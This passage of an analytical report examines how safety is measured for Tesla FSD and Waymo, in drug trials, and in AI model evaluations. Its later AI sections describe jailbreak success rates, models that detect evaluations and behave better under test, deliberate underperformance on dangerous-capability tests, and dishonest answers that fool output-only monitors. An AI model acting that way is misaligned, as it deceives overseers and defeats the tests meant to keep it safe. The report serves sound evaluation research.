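| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 12,668 | 24,990 | 2.5 |

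The overall ratio of 2.5 overstates FSD's advantage, because 63% of its miles were on highways, where crashes are rarest, against 46% for manual driving. A reader can correct for this by multiplying the manual drivers' collision rate on each type of road by FSD's miles there. Over those miles, manual drivers would have had 257 + 92 + 321 + 82 = 752 collisions. FSD had 382, so the ratio falls to 2.0. This calculation gives 4.8 when the same FSD record is compared with early Teslas without active safety features.

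A ratio of 2.0 still doesn't show that FSD halves the risk of a crash. Drivers decide when to turn it on, and Tesla says that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. The ratio could be 2.0 even if FSD made no difference. This would happen if hard miles were three times as dangerous as easy ones, drivers used FSD only on easy miles, and half the manual miles were hard. Real drivers are surely less consistent than that, but nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of the gap comes from when drivers choose to use FSD.

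The cars in the two groups may also differ. The FSD figures come only from cars with Tesla's newest computer, Hardware 4, while the manual group seems to include every Tesla with active safety features. The same dashboard has a separate study of lane changes, in which Tesla limited the manual group to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. Tesla could publish collision rates for that group too.

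Tesla warns regulators not to read its comparisons "as causal estimates from a randomized experiment", but it could run something close to such an experiment. It could give a free month of FSD to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was on at the time. The drivers' choice of when to use FSD would then not bias the result.

### What a fair comparison requires

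*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for studies that compare driverless cars with human drivers. Researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, several universities and other companies wrote it for fully driverless systems, but much of it also applies to Tesla's report.

The first recommendation is that a company count the same kind of crash for its own vehicles and for human drivers, on similar roads in similar places. The units have to match as well. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. Fleet operators count crashed vehicles, so they need a human benchmark that does the same. In US data, counting crashes instead would make human drivers look 1.8 times safer than they are.

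Where researchers can't remove a bias, Scanlon and colleagues advise them to try several assumptions and report how the result changes, or to choose the assumption that makes the driverless car look worse. They also ask for a table describing the two groups, as in a drug trial, and enough detail for someone with the same data to repeat the calculation. Tesla's November report compares FSD with three different groups, but its national comparison does not follow the first recommendation, and its choice of crashes favours Tesla.

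Another recommendation is to publish crashes per mile. Tesla publishes miles per crash, and on that measure an increase from 750,000 to 1 million looks the same as an increase from 250,000 to 500,000, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

### Waymo's human benchmarks

Waymo says that its Safety Impact Hub, a public website with its crash rates and those of human drivers, follows these recommendations. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

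Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for NHTSA's estimate that 32% are not reported to the police.

These choices greatly affect the result. The benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is 66% below the first and 90% below the second, so a company free to pick one city for everything could report almost any reduction in between. The adjustment for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so its advantage there is probably larger than it appears.

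Waymo also chose a less favorable measure for its headline figure, counting crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved. If it counted only airbags in its own cars, as Tesla does, it would have 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes involving crossing traffic at intersections, compared with the 241 predicted by the benchmark, and 34 rear-end airbag crashes, compared with 57 predicted.

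The benchmark does not work for minor bumps. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports to NHTSA, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely call the police about a bump like that, so comparing Waymo's total number of collisions with police records makes Waymo look much worse than it is.

### Three crashes where fifty were expected

Readers can work out the counts behind a result if they have both the percentage reduction and the difference in counts. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected, or 47 fewer. The expected number was therefore 47 / 0.94 = 50, and Waymo's cars were in 50 - 47 = 3 such crashes.

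The hub's city figures confirm this. Waymo lists a reduction of 100% in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so all the crashes must have happened in Phoenix and San Francisco. In Phoenix, Waymo had driven 80.6 million miles. At the benchmark rate of 0.12 crashes per million miles, 9.7 crashes would be expected, and a reduction of 89.5% leaves one. The same calculation for San Francisco leaves two.

For three observed crashes, the exact 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8. If we treat the 50 crashes expected of human drivers as exact, the interval for the reduction is 82% to 99%. This is strong evidence of fewer serious crashes, but "94%" sounds more precise than three crashes can justify. The results for individual cities are much less certain. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance Waymo had covered by June. An equally dangerous fleet would have had about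 a one in seven chance of having none, so the 100% reduction there is very weak evidence.

By June the figures were 95% and 55 fewer, which implies 58 expected crashes and still only three observed. The human benchmark had meanwhile fallen from 0.23 to 0.21 per million miles, which makes Waymo's reduction slightly smaller. The hub has release notes for such revisions. The unchanged count doesn't show that Waymo drove another 51 million miles without a serious injury, because Waymo counts a crash in this category only when a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" until it gets the report. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

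Waymo provides downloads of its mileage in each city, the NHTSA report number of every crash it counted, and the human and Waymo mileage in each small area used for the weighting. An outsider can use these to rebuild the benchmark or replace it with another. Tesla's dashboard has no comparable data on individual crashes. However, the mileage on Waymo's hub is the company's own figure. Scanlon and colleagues cite two studies by outside researchers who used NHTSA's crash reports, but the studies date from 2023 and 2024, when Waymo had driven a small fraction of its present mileage.

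One remaining objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a Waymo could be safer than the average and still be worse than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It does have some evidence on new cars, from a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. If that holds for crashes as well, the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

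Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage is an annual average, so Waymo can't adjust the comparison for the hours its cars drive. No one can adjust for snow either, because Waymo's five cities get hardly any, so its results may not carry over to snowier cities.

### Human scores in AI tests

AI developers mostly compare a new model with an older one. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores only with those of its predecessors. Readers could see that the new model scored higher, but not whether any of the scores were high enough to be a concern.

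Scores from human experts help readers judge what a model's score means. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues tested AI models on 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and gave expert virologists questions from their own specialities. The experts, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts. If an earlier model had scored 30%, comparing the newer models with it would suggest modest progress, but the human average would show that even the earlier model had outscored the average expert.

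A company can make its model look better by comparing it with experts who are tired, badly paid, short of time or answering outside their field. Under the STREAM standard, developers should therefore describe who took the test, how they scored and under what conditions, or explain why they have no human baseline. Even a well-run baseline only compares answers to questions, so a model that beats virologists on a written test may be less useful to a novice in a laboratory than its score suggests.

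A trial with a control group more directly measures how much a model helps people. For its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. If the control group had used an older AI model and scored 42%, the same 63% would have been only 1.5 times as much. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures what the model adds to a world without AI, and the second measures what it adds to the models people already have. A developer that reports only the second could release a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and never report a large increase in risk.

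Comparing a model with an earlier one can also be unfair if the developer tests them in different setups. For example, OpenAI's test of unauthorised actions compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol running without its production safeguards. If Astra had safeguards switched on, some of its advantage may be due to them. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the rate of unauthorised actions for each model with and without its safeguards.

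## Test conditions and scoring rules

Most safety results, including OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, depend on how the developer set up the test. To rerun a test, an outsider has to know what the developer tested, how it ran the test and how it scored the results. Other readers need the same details to judge where the result applies.

| | Driving | Drug trials | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
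| The product | Software and hardware version | Drug and dose | Exact model version and active safeguards |
| Where the result applies | Operational design domain | Eligibility rules for patients | Kinds of request, languages and products covered |
| How people used it | Miles with the system switched on | Treatment as patients received it | Elicitation, including tools and budget |

For drug trials, the CONSORT checklist requires investigators to report the rules for which patients could join, enough detail about the treatment for someone else to repeat it, and how patients actually received it. Suppose a trial tests a blood pressure drug at 10 mg a day on adults under 65, and a third of them skip half their doses. Doctors can't assume the result holds for an 80-year-old, or for a patient who takes every pill.

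Driving companies are less precise. Tesla separates highways from other roads, but Koopman objects that its definition of a highway is unclear, because Tesla mentions only map data, lane count and controlled access. In a Pennsylvania data set Koopman cites, state highways without limited access had 6.5 times the fatality rate of the Pennsylvania Turnpike. If Tesla counts only roads like the turnpike as highways, its highway figure is of little use to someone who commutes on a state route.

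AI developers often test several versions of a model before release, and the released version may not be one of them. In 2024 OpenAI published a system card for o1, an early reasoning model. Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card's data did not describe the released model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out the STREAM standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to say which versions they tested and whether any was identical to the released one. If none was, the developer should estimate how much the tested and released versions differ in ability.

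SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had two unfinished versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. The later one scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the next model scores 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The six-point gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores could come from changes OpenAI made before release, different test software or a different treatment of refusals. A reader who took 53% as the released model's score would think GPT-5.6 had improved on it by 15 points instead of about nine.

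A developer could truthfully publish different scores for the same model depending on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, training and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of elicitation with an invented model that averages 47.3% on a test in a standard setup. It averages 52.6% with extra software to help it work through the task, and reaches 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and is scored on the best of five answers to each question.

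Readers can easily overlook the number of attempts because developers often put it in a label. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how developers describe their tests. One developer reported hacking challenges as "pass@12", which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. It reported multiple-choice biology questions as "consensus@32", which takes the model's most common answer out of 32. Neither score shows how often a single attempt succeeds.

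Few developers describe their elicitation fully. None of the three spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues examined did so for any chemical or biological test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how well they described the testers' access and resources, such as computing power, time and funding. The average score was 0.35.

### Why a dangerous model can score low

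A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often can't tell whether the model lacks it, the testers did a poor job of eliciting it, or safeguards kept the model from showing it. In the last two cases, an attacker could still gain access to the ability by working harder than the testers or getting around the safeguards.

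Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol a task that involved evading DNA order screening, the version OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. A variant without refusals or filters then set a new record on the same task, although its method would be inconvenient in practice. Anyone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

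Developers can help readers choose between the explanations by reporting the facts in the right-hand column below.

| Explanation for a low score | Facts that support it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | The score stays low without refusals and after serious elicitation, and the answers contain real scientific errors |
| The testers elicited it badly | The score rises with better tools, more attempts or a larger budget, or the model fails for trivial reasons |
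| Safeguards held it back | The model refused many questions, and a version without refusals scores much higher |

SecureBio found a failure of this kind in its GPT-5.5 tests, where the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted code with indentation errors that a patient user could fix in a minute.

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score. OpenAI's o1 did better with safeguards than without on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages a model's abilities. This is a good reason to test both versions and publish both results.

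Developers also have to decide how to score refusals. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, ahead of the unfinished GPT-5.5's 53.2%. Counting each refusal as zero would lower GPT-5.4's score to about 48% (0.84 × 57.2) and put it behind. Excluding refusals gives the more useful ranking for a reader worried about what happens when someone gets past them.

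Leaving out refusals can produce a score based on very few questions. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about especially dangerous pathogens after refusing more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been unusually easy. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sensibly tells readers to consider the score without refusals alongside the raw score and the refusal rate.

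A refusal rate can overstate how often a model withholds help. In one protein design task, the unfinished GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run, but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A developer that counted every stated refusal would report a rate of 100%, though many of the answers contained useful help.

### Which crashes count

Driving companies also have to decide what counts as a failure. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before it. According to Koopman, Tesla says drivers need this long to recognise a hazard and take over. NHTSA's Standing General Order uses a thirty-second window. If FSD made a mistake and the driver took over seven seconds before a serious crash, Tesla would have to report the crash to NHTSA but would leave it out of its own FSD figures.

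Koopman argues that surprised drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond, and that a longer window would probably reveal more crashes to which FSD contributed. A longer window would also include some crashes unrelated to FSD, since a driver might switch it off, turn into a side street and hit a wall 20 seconds later. Neither five seconds nor 30 is clearly the right window, so Tesla should publish both counts. It already has to identify crashes that happen within 30 seconds of FSD being in use for NHTSA.

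Until it does, readers can estimate how much the choice might matter. Tesla's European dashboard showed 382 major collisions with FSD where manual drivers would have had 752 on the same mix of roads, a ratio of 2.0. If the dashboard uses the five-second rule, and a thirty-second window added 10% to the FSD count, there would be 420 collisions and the ratio would fall to 1.8. The longer window would have to nearly double the count to eliminate FSD's advantage, which seems unlikely.

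A severity threshold can change a total much more. A company that ignored the 41% of collisions in which speeds changed by less than 1 mph would report 59 collisions for every 100 that Waymo does. That share ranges from 36% in Austin to 49% in Atlanta, so the threshold would also lower some cities' totals more than others.

The 41% figure includes collisions between vehicles and those involving only one vehicle, but not those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. This is sensible because a slow car can injure a pedestrian without noticeably slowing down.

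Waymo makes these severity judgements itself, using a crash model and data from its own sensors. Waymo (2025) reports in its safety hub release notes that it re-examined three crashes with small animals and reclassified them as below 1 mph. Three crashes hardly affect the total, but the note lets outsiders find them in NHTSA's data and see what Waymo changed.

The rules for reporting crashes also affect the share of minor bumps among reported crashes. Waymo's share fell from 45% when its fleet had driven about 127 million miles to 41% by 221 million. In 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, so companies no longer had to report some of the mildest incidents. The share could therefore have fallen even if Waymo's collisions did not become more severe.

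IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study with a much stricter threshold for counting crashes. Researchers at the institute, which US insurers fund, reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the 22% that they thought a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. They included every crash in which an airbag deployed. When someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely.

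The study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. Waymo had 64 in about 50 million miles, so human drivers would have had about 200 over that distance (64 / 0.32). The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly left out about 136 Waymo crashes. Individual judgements may be debatable, but errors on that scale are hard to imagine.

A threshold can also exclude the failures a critic cares about most. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide while avoiding it, the crash won't count against Waymo.

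### One correct answer or all of them

OpenAI's tests of o3 show how a scoring rule can hide progress in a dangerous ability. OpenAI's card for o3, published on April 16, 2025, included an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model had to choose one correct answer to each question. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's models were not getting better at practical virology.

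SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to pick out all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models this way, the newer model, o3, scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Guessing is less likely to succeed in the harder format. On a question with four options and one right answer, a guess is right 25% of the time. In the format that Reflection AI describes, each question has between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it classifies all of them correctly. Tossing a coin for each statement would succeed on about 6% of questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten.

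Requiring every answer also magnifies small differences in knowledge. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right with probability q⁵:

o3: q⁵ = 0.44, so q ≈ 0.85

o1: q⁵ = 0.35, so q ≈ 0.81

If errors are independent, a difference of four points per statement becomes nine points per question. Real models' errors surely aren't independent, but the difference would still grow to some degree as long as a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong.

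The format may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI's early version had a slightly different set of questions, and OpenAI and SecureBio may have elicited the models differently. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its limit, so even a better model could not score higher. Testing this would require giving both models the same questions in both formats, with the same setup.

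OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement. In the same card, it explained why it had changed a different biology test from multiple choice to written answers.

SecureBio still uses the harder format. An unfinished version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on it, and SecureBio reports about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol run without OpenAI's Codex software. These results can be compared with o3's 44%, but not with the 59% in OpenAI's card.

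### How often graders are wrong

Some tests can be scored without human judgement, such as a hacking test that automatically checks whether the model got into the target computer. But when a model writes a long answer, a judge has to decide whether it is correct or harmful. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025) describes the trade-offs between types of judge. Experts can assess complex answers but are slow and expensive. Crowdworkers are cheaper but may miss subtle errors. AI judges are faster than either but can be biased.

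Under STREAM, developers should describe their graders and report how often they agree. A simple percentage can be misleading if most answers are harmless. Suppose two experts each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, but only five of these are the same. The experts agree on 90 answers, five harmful and 85 harmless, so the developer could report 90% agreement. But if they had each flagged 10 answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that McCaslin and colleagues suggest, corrects for this:

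(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Readers can see much more clearly from a kappa of 0.44 than from "90% agreement" that the experts often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

Many developers use an autograder, an AI model that scores another model's answers. Its accuracy may differ from one tested model to the next. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two equally unsafe systems and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. For 100 answers from each system, their figures imply these counts:

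| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers the grader catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers it flags by mistake | 8 | 15 |
| Answers it grades correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Measured rate of harmful answers | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much worse only because the grader flags its answers more readily. A developer that reported "80% accurate on both systems" would be telling the truth and would still leave readers with the wrong ranking. Readers can correct the result if they also know the share of harmful answers the grader catches (c) and the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake (f):

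true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

For System B, c is 0.9 and f is 0.3, so the true rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%.

False alarms distort the measured rate most when harmful answers are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 59 in total, nearly six times the true number.

To estimate c and f, a developer can have experts regrade some of the answers. In a sample text for STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues describe three experts who check a random 192 of 1,920 answers. If only 1% of answers were harmful, a random sample of 192 would contain about two harmful ones, far too few to estimate how many the grader misses. The developer should add answers that experts have already judged harmful, and report the error rates separately for each model it compares.

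This problem also arises in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automatic judges, one based on GPT-4, often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably.

### Comparing attack success rates

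An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that attackers get a model to comply with. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

In one comparison of attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, researchers generated 392 answers to each request with a new method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one answer with an older method. They reported that the new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. With 392 independent attempts, even a method with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the unequal comparison to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

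They also tested what an attacker could achieve without a special method. They took 160 requests from another study and put each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that makes its answers more random. Their grader judged at least one answer a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 specialised attacks in the other study had reached 88% on the same model. The five-point gap may not be reliable because the two studies used different graders, but most of the specialised attacks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

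Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the original study, attacks using the ten requests about political activities succeeded against GPT-4 more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one of those ten cases, which makes the success rate less alarming. Besides the number of attempts, readers therefore need the rule for success and enough of the requests to judge whether a good model should refuse them.

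### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. An AI model can also behave differently during a test, without anyone programming it to. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, found that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly" (quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues). The report also concluded that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

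Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of whether a model deceives its users. In 750 runs, the model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and it deceives nobody. In the other 250, it does not mention a test and deceives the user 10 times. The overall rate of deception is 1%, but the rate is 4% in the runs with no mention of a test. If the model rarely mentions a test in ordinary use, the 4% rate may better predict how often it will deceive users there.

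The developer should publish both figures, along with the number of runs in each group and the method for finding mentions of testing. Even then, the 4% would be uncertain. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate in ordinary use could be higher. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, the most obviously artificial scenarios may also have given the model the least reason to deceive.

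Rerunning the same scenarios in a more realistic form would provide better evidence. The developer could remove obvious clues that the scenario is a test, such as invented company names or implausibly easy access to secret files. It could then report how often the model mentions being tested and how often it misbehaves in each version. If misbehaviour rises without the clues, the original result was too optimistic. If misbehaviour stays the same while mentions of testing fall sharply, readers have some reason to think the model behaves similarly outside tests.

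A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately answer badly. This would be a fourth explanation for a low score, and turning off the safeguards would not rule it out. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a related finding by Panfilov and colleagues, who showed that leading models can respond to harmful requests with dishonest answers that fool every tested monitor that looks only at the output. An autograder may therefore count an answer as a successful attack even though it would have been useless to the attacker. Experts who check whether the answer would work can catch this, but they can't easily tell whether a wrong answer was deliberate.

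## Definitions fixed in advance and changes recorded

A company that chooses its scoring rule after seeing the answers can usually find one that makes the result look good. Suppose, for example, that a drug does nothing and investigators measure 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the investigators then write their article about that outcome, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 5%.

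Pre-specification prevents this. It means fixing the outcomes, thresholds and analysis in a dated record before anyone knows the results, and it takes three steps:

1. Before the test, the company publishes what it will measure, how it will calculate the result and what would count as failure. It does this somewhere it can't quietly edit later.
2. It runs the test and does the planned analysis.
3. It reports every planned result, and lists each departure from the plan with the date and the reason.

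The company can still run other analyses, as long as it labels the results as unplanned. An outsider can check all this without raw data by comparing the plan with the report.

### How drug trials do it

Since 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has had a policy of considering a trial for publication only if the investigators registered it before the first patient enrolled. Registration exposes trials that nobody publishes. But registry entries are short and often vague about the analysis, so investigators also write a protocol and a statistical analysis plan. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the CONSORT checklist, says the trial's steering committee should sign off the protocol before assigning any patients, and the analysis plan before closing the dataset. Each later version should record what changed, when and why.

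Several items on the CONSORT checklist let readers compare a trial's plan with the published article. Investigators must give the registry, registration number and date, and say where to find the protocol and analysis plan. They must report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned. They must also distinguish planned subgroup analyses from unplanned ones.

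The checklist requires investigators to define each outcome by its exact variable (such as systolic pressure), the metric (such as change from the start of the trial), the method of combining patients' results (such as the mean) and the time point. With two options for each of the first three and three possible time points, an outcome listed only as "blood pressure" could mean 24 different results. They would be closely related, but some would look better than others.

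The same patients can show a large effect or almost none, depending on how the outcome is defined. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 when the two groups do equally well, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. Without a dated plan, a reader could not have ruled out that the original investigators picked their definition to suit the result, though nobody showed that they had.

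### What COMPare found

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those fixed in advance without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) measured it by checking every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. CONSORT listed all five as endorsing its checklist.

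For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial began. If none was public, they used the registry entry as it stood at that time. One researcher searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, a second verified the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. If an article declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

| Outcomes | Planned | Reported anywhere in the article | Unreported |
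|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Secondary | 818 | 451 | 367 |

The investigators also added 365 outcomes to the articles without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. They declared only about 14% of their new outcomes as new. Another five outcomes had moved between primary and secondary. Goldacre and colleagues counted 756 discrepancies in total (19 + 367 + 365 + 5). They published their coding sheet for every trial, and after a year of criticism from editors and investigators, they knew of two errors in the 756.

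The total of 365 depends on how outcomes are counted. The team treated each time point as a separate outcome, so one *BMJ* trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years had 21 undeclared outcomes. The trial's researchers complained that this exaggerated the problem, and their criticism of the total was fair. But 13 of the 67 trials failed to report at least one planned primary outcome, which is serious however the secondary outcomes are counted.

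Later studies in single fields found similar results. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in a primary outcome in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and liver disease trials, most often a different time of measurement. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that the primary outcomes in 222 of 466 articles differed wholly or partly from those in the registry, and that only four articles gave specific reasons.

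Some of these changes were surely innocent, but if they all were, they shouldn't consistently favour the drug. Prieto and colleagues cite a study of 180 trials in which 54 of the 82 major discrepancies with a known p-value favoured a statistically significant result. They also cite a study of 389 trials in which those with a changed primary outcome reported larger effects than the rest. Both findings are what one would expect if some investigators switched outcomes on purpose, though neither proves that anyone did.

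### How the journals and authors replied

The COMPare team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials that needed correcting. The journals published 23 of the letters. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, the *BMJ* and *Annals* posted all of theirs online, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average of 150 days.

NEJM's editors argued that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and protocol. That is possible in principle, but it took the team between one and seven hours per trial. When the editors checked a hepatitis C trial, they mistook the fourth week of treatment for the fourth week after treatment. NEJM and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but their articles included an average of 2.9 and 4.1 undeclared new outcomes, respectively.

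The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". But the COMPare team did not object to declared changes, and *Annals* articles declared only 6% of their new outcomes. The journal later improved. According to COMPare, it now requires a protocol with dated amendments for every trial and plans to publish the protocol with the article.

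In a companion paper also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of the 20 research teams that answered the published letters. The investigators behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for stubborn high blood pressure, replied that they had listed all their outcomes before they learned which patients got which drug. Listing outcomes that early stops investigators from choosing the one on which a drug did best. But readers have to trust the investigators about who knew what and when, which is why CONSORT sets the deadline at the start of the trial. The investigators had also registered different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither list matched their protocol from June, which left three plans they could choose between later.

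### Waymo's release notes

A robotaxi company can't fix every definition in advance, because its cars keep driving while regulators change the reporting rules and researchers improve their methods. It can, however, keep a log of the changes it makes.

Waymo (2025) records changes to the crash statistics on its Safety Impact Hub. Its notes cover six releases between September 2024 and September 2025, with links to the data files for each. Two changes in October 2024 affected the comparison with human drivers in opposite directions.

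The first change widened the definition of an injury crash. Waymo had originally left out crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. It began reading the descriptions of these crashes and including them, which added four from earlier releases. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the minibike then slid into a Waymo's path. In the notes, Waymo gives the report number of each added crash and thanks two outsiders whose comments led to some of the changes in that release.

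The second change made Waymo look better. The company re-weighted the human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. This raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. Waymo's reasoning is sound, and the company kept the old comparison in its downloads, so outsiders can check how much of its advantage comes from the new method. If the re-weighting still has the same effect, Waymo's 2026 figure of 82% fewer injury crashes would be about 77% under the old benchmark (1 − 0.18 × 1.29).

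In September 2025, Waymo announced that it would stop comparing its minor property damage crashes with those of human drivers, because NHTSA's new $1,000 damage threshold for crash reports applies to only some crashes. Waymo must still report a crash if its car lightly bumps another car, but may not have to if another car lightly bumps its own. No human benchmark makes this distinction, so dropping the comparison was reasonable. Waymo also began marking which version of NHTSA's rules each crash report came under, so readers can separate the two periods.

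In the archived files, the crash list marks each crash yes or no under each definition, such as injury or airbag deployment. A reader can count the crashes that meet any definition, divide by the miles driven, and compare releases to see which crashes changed category.

In January 2025 Waymo disclosed that its October crash list had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although the rates on its website were correct. Anyone who counted the injury crashes in that list would have found eight too few.

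The log can also be wrong. In the March 2025 edition of the notes, Waymo left out the January entry, which reported the error, but it was back by September. This was probably an editing slip, because the March edition gives the October release a date that belongs to the January one. Still, a company can edit a log on its own website without anyone noticing, so it helps if someone else keeps dated copies.

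### When old and new figures can't be compared

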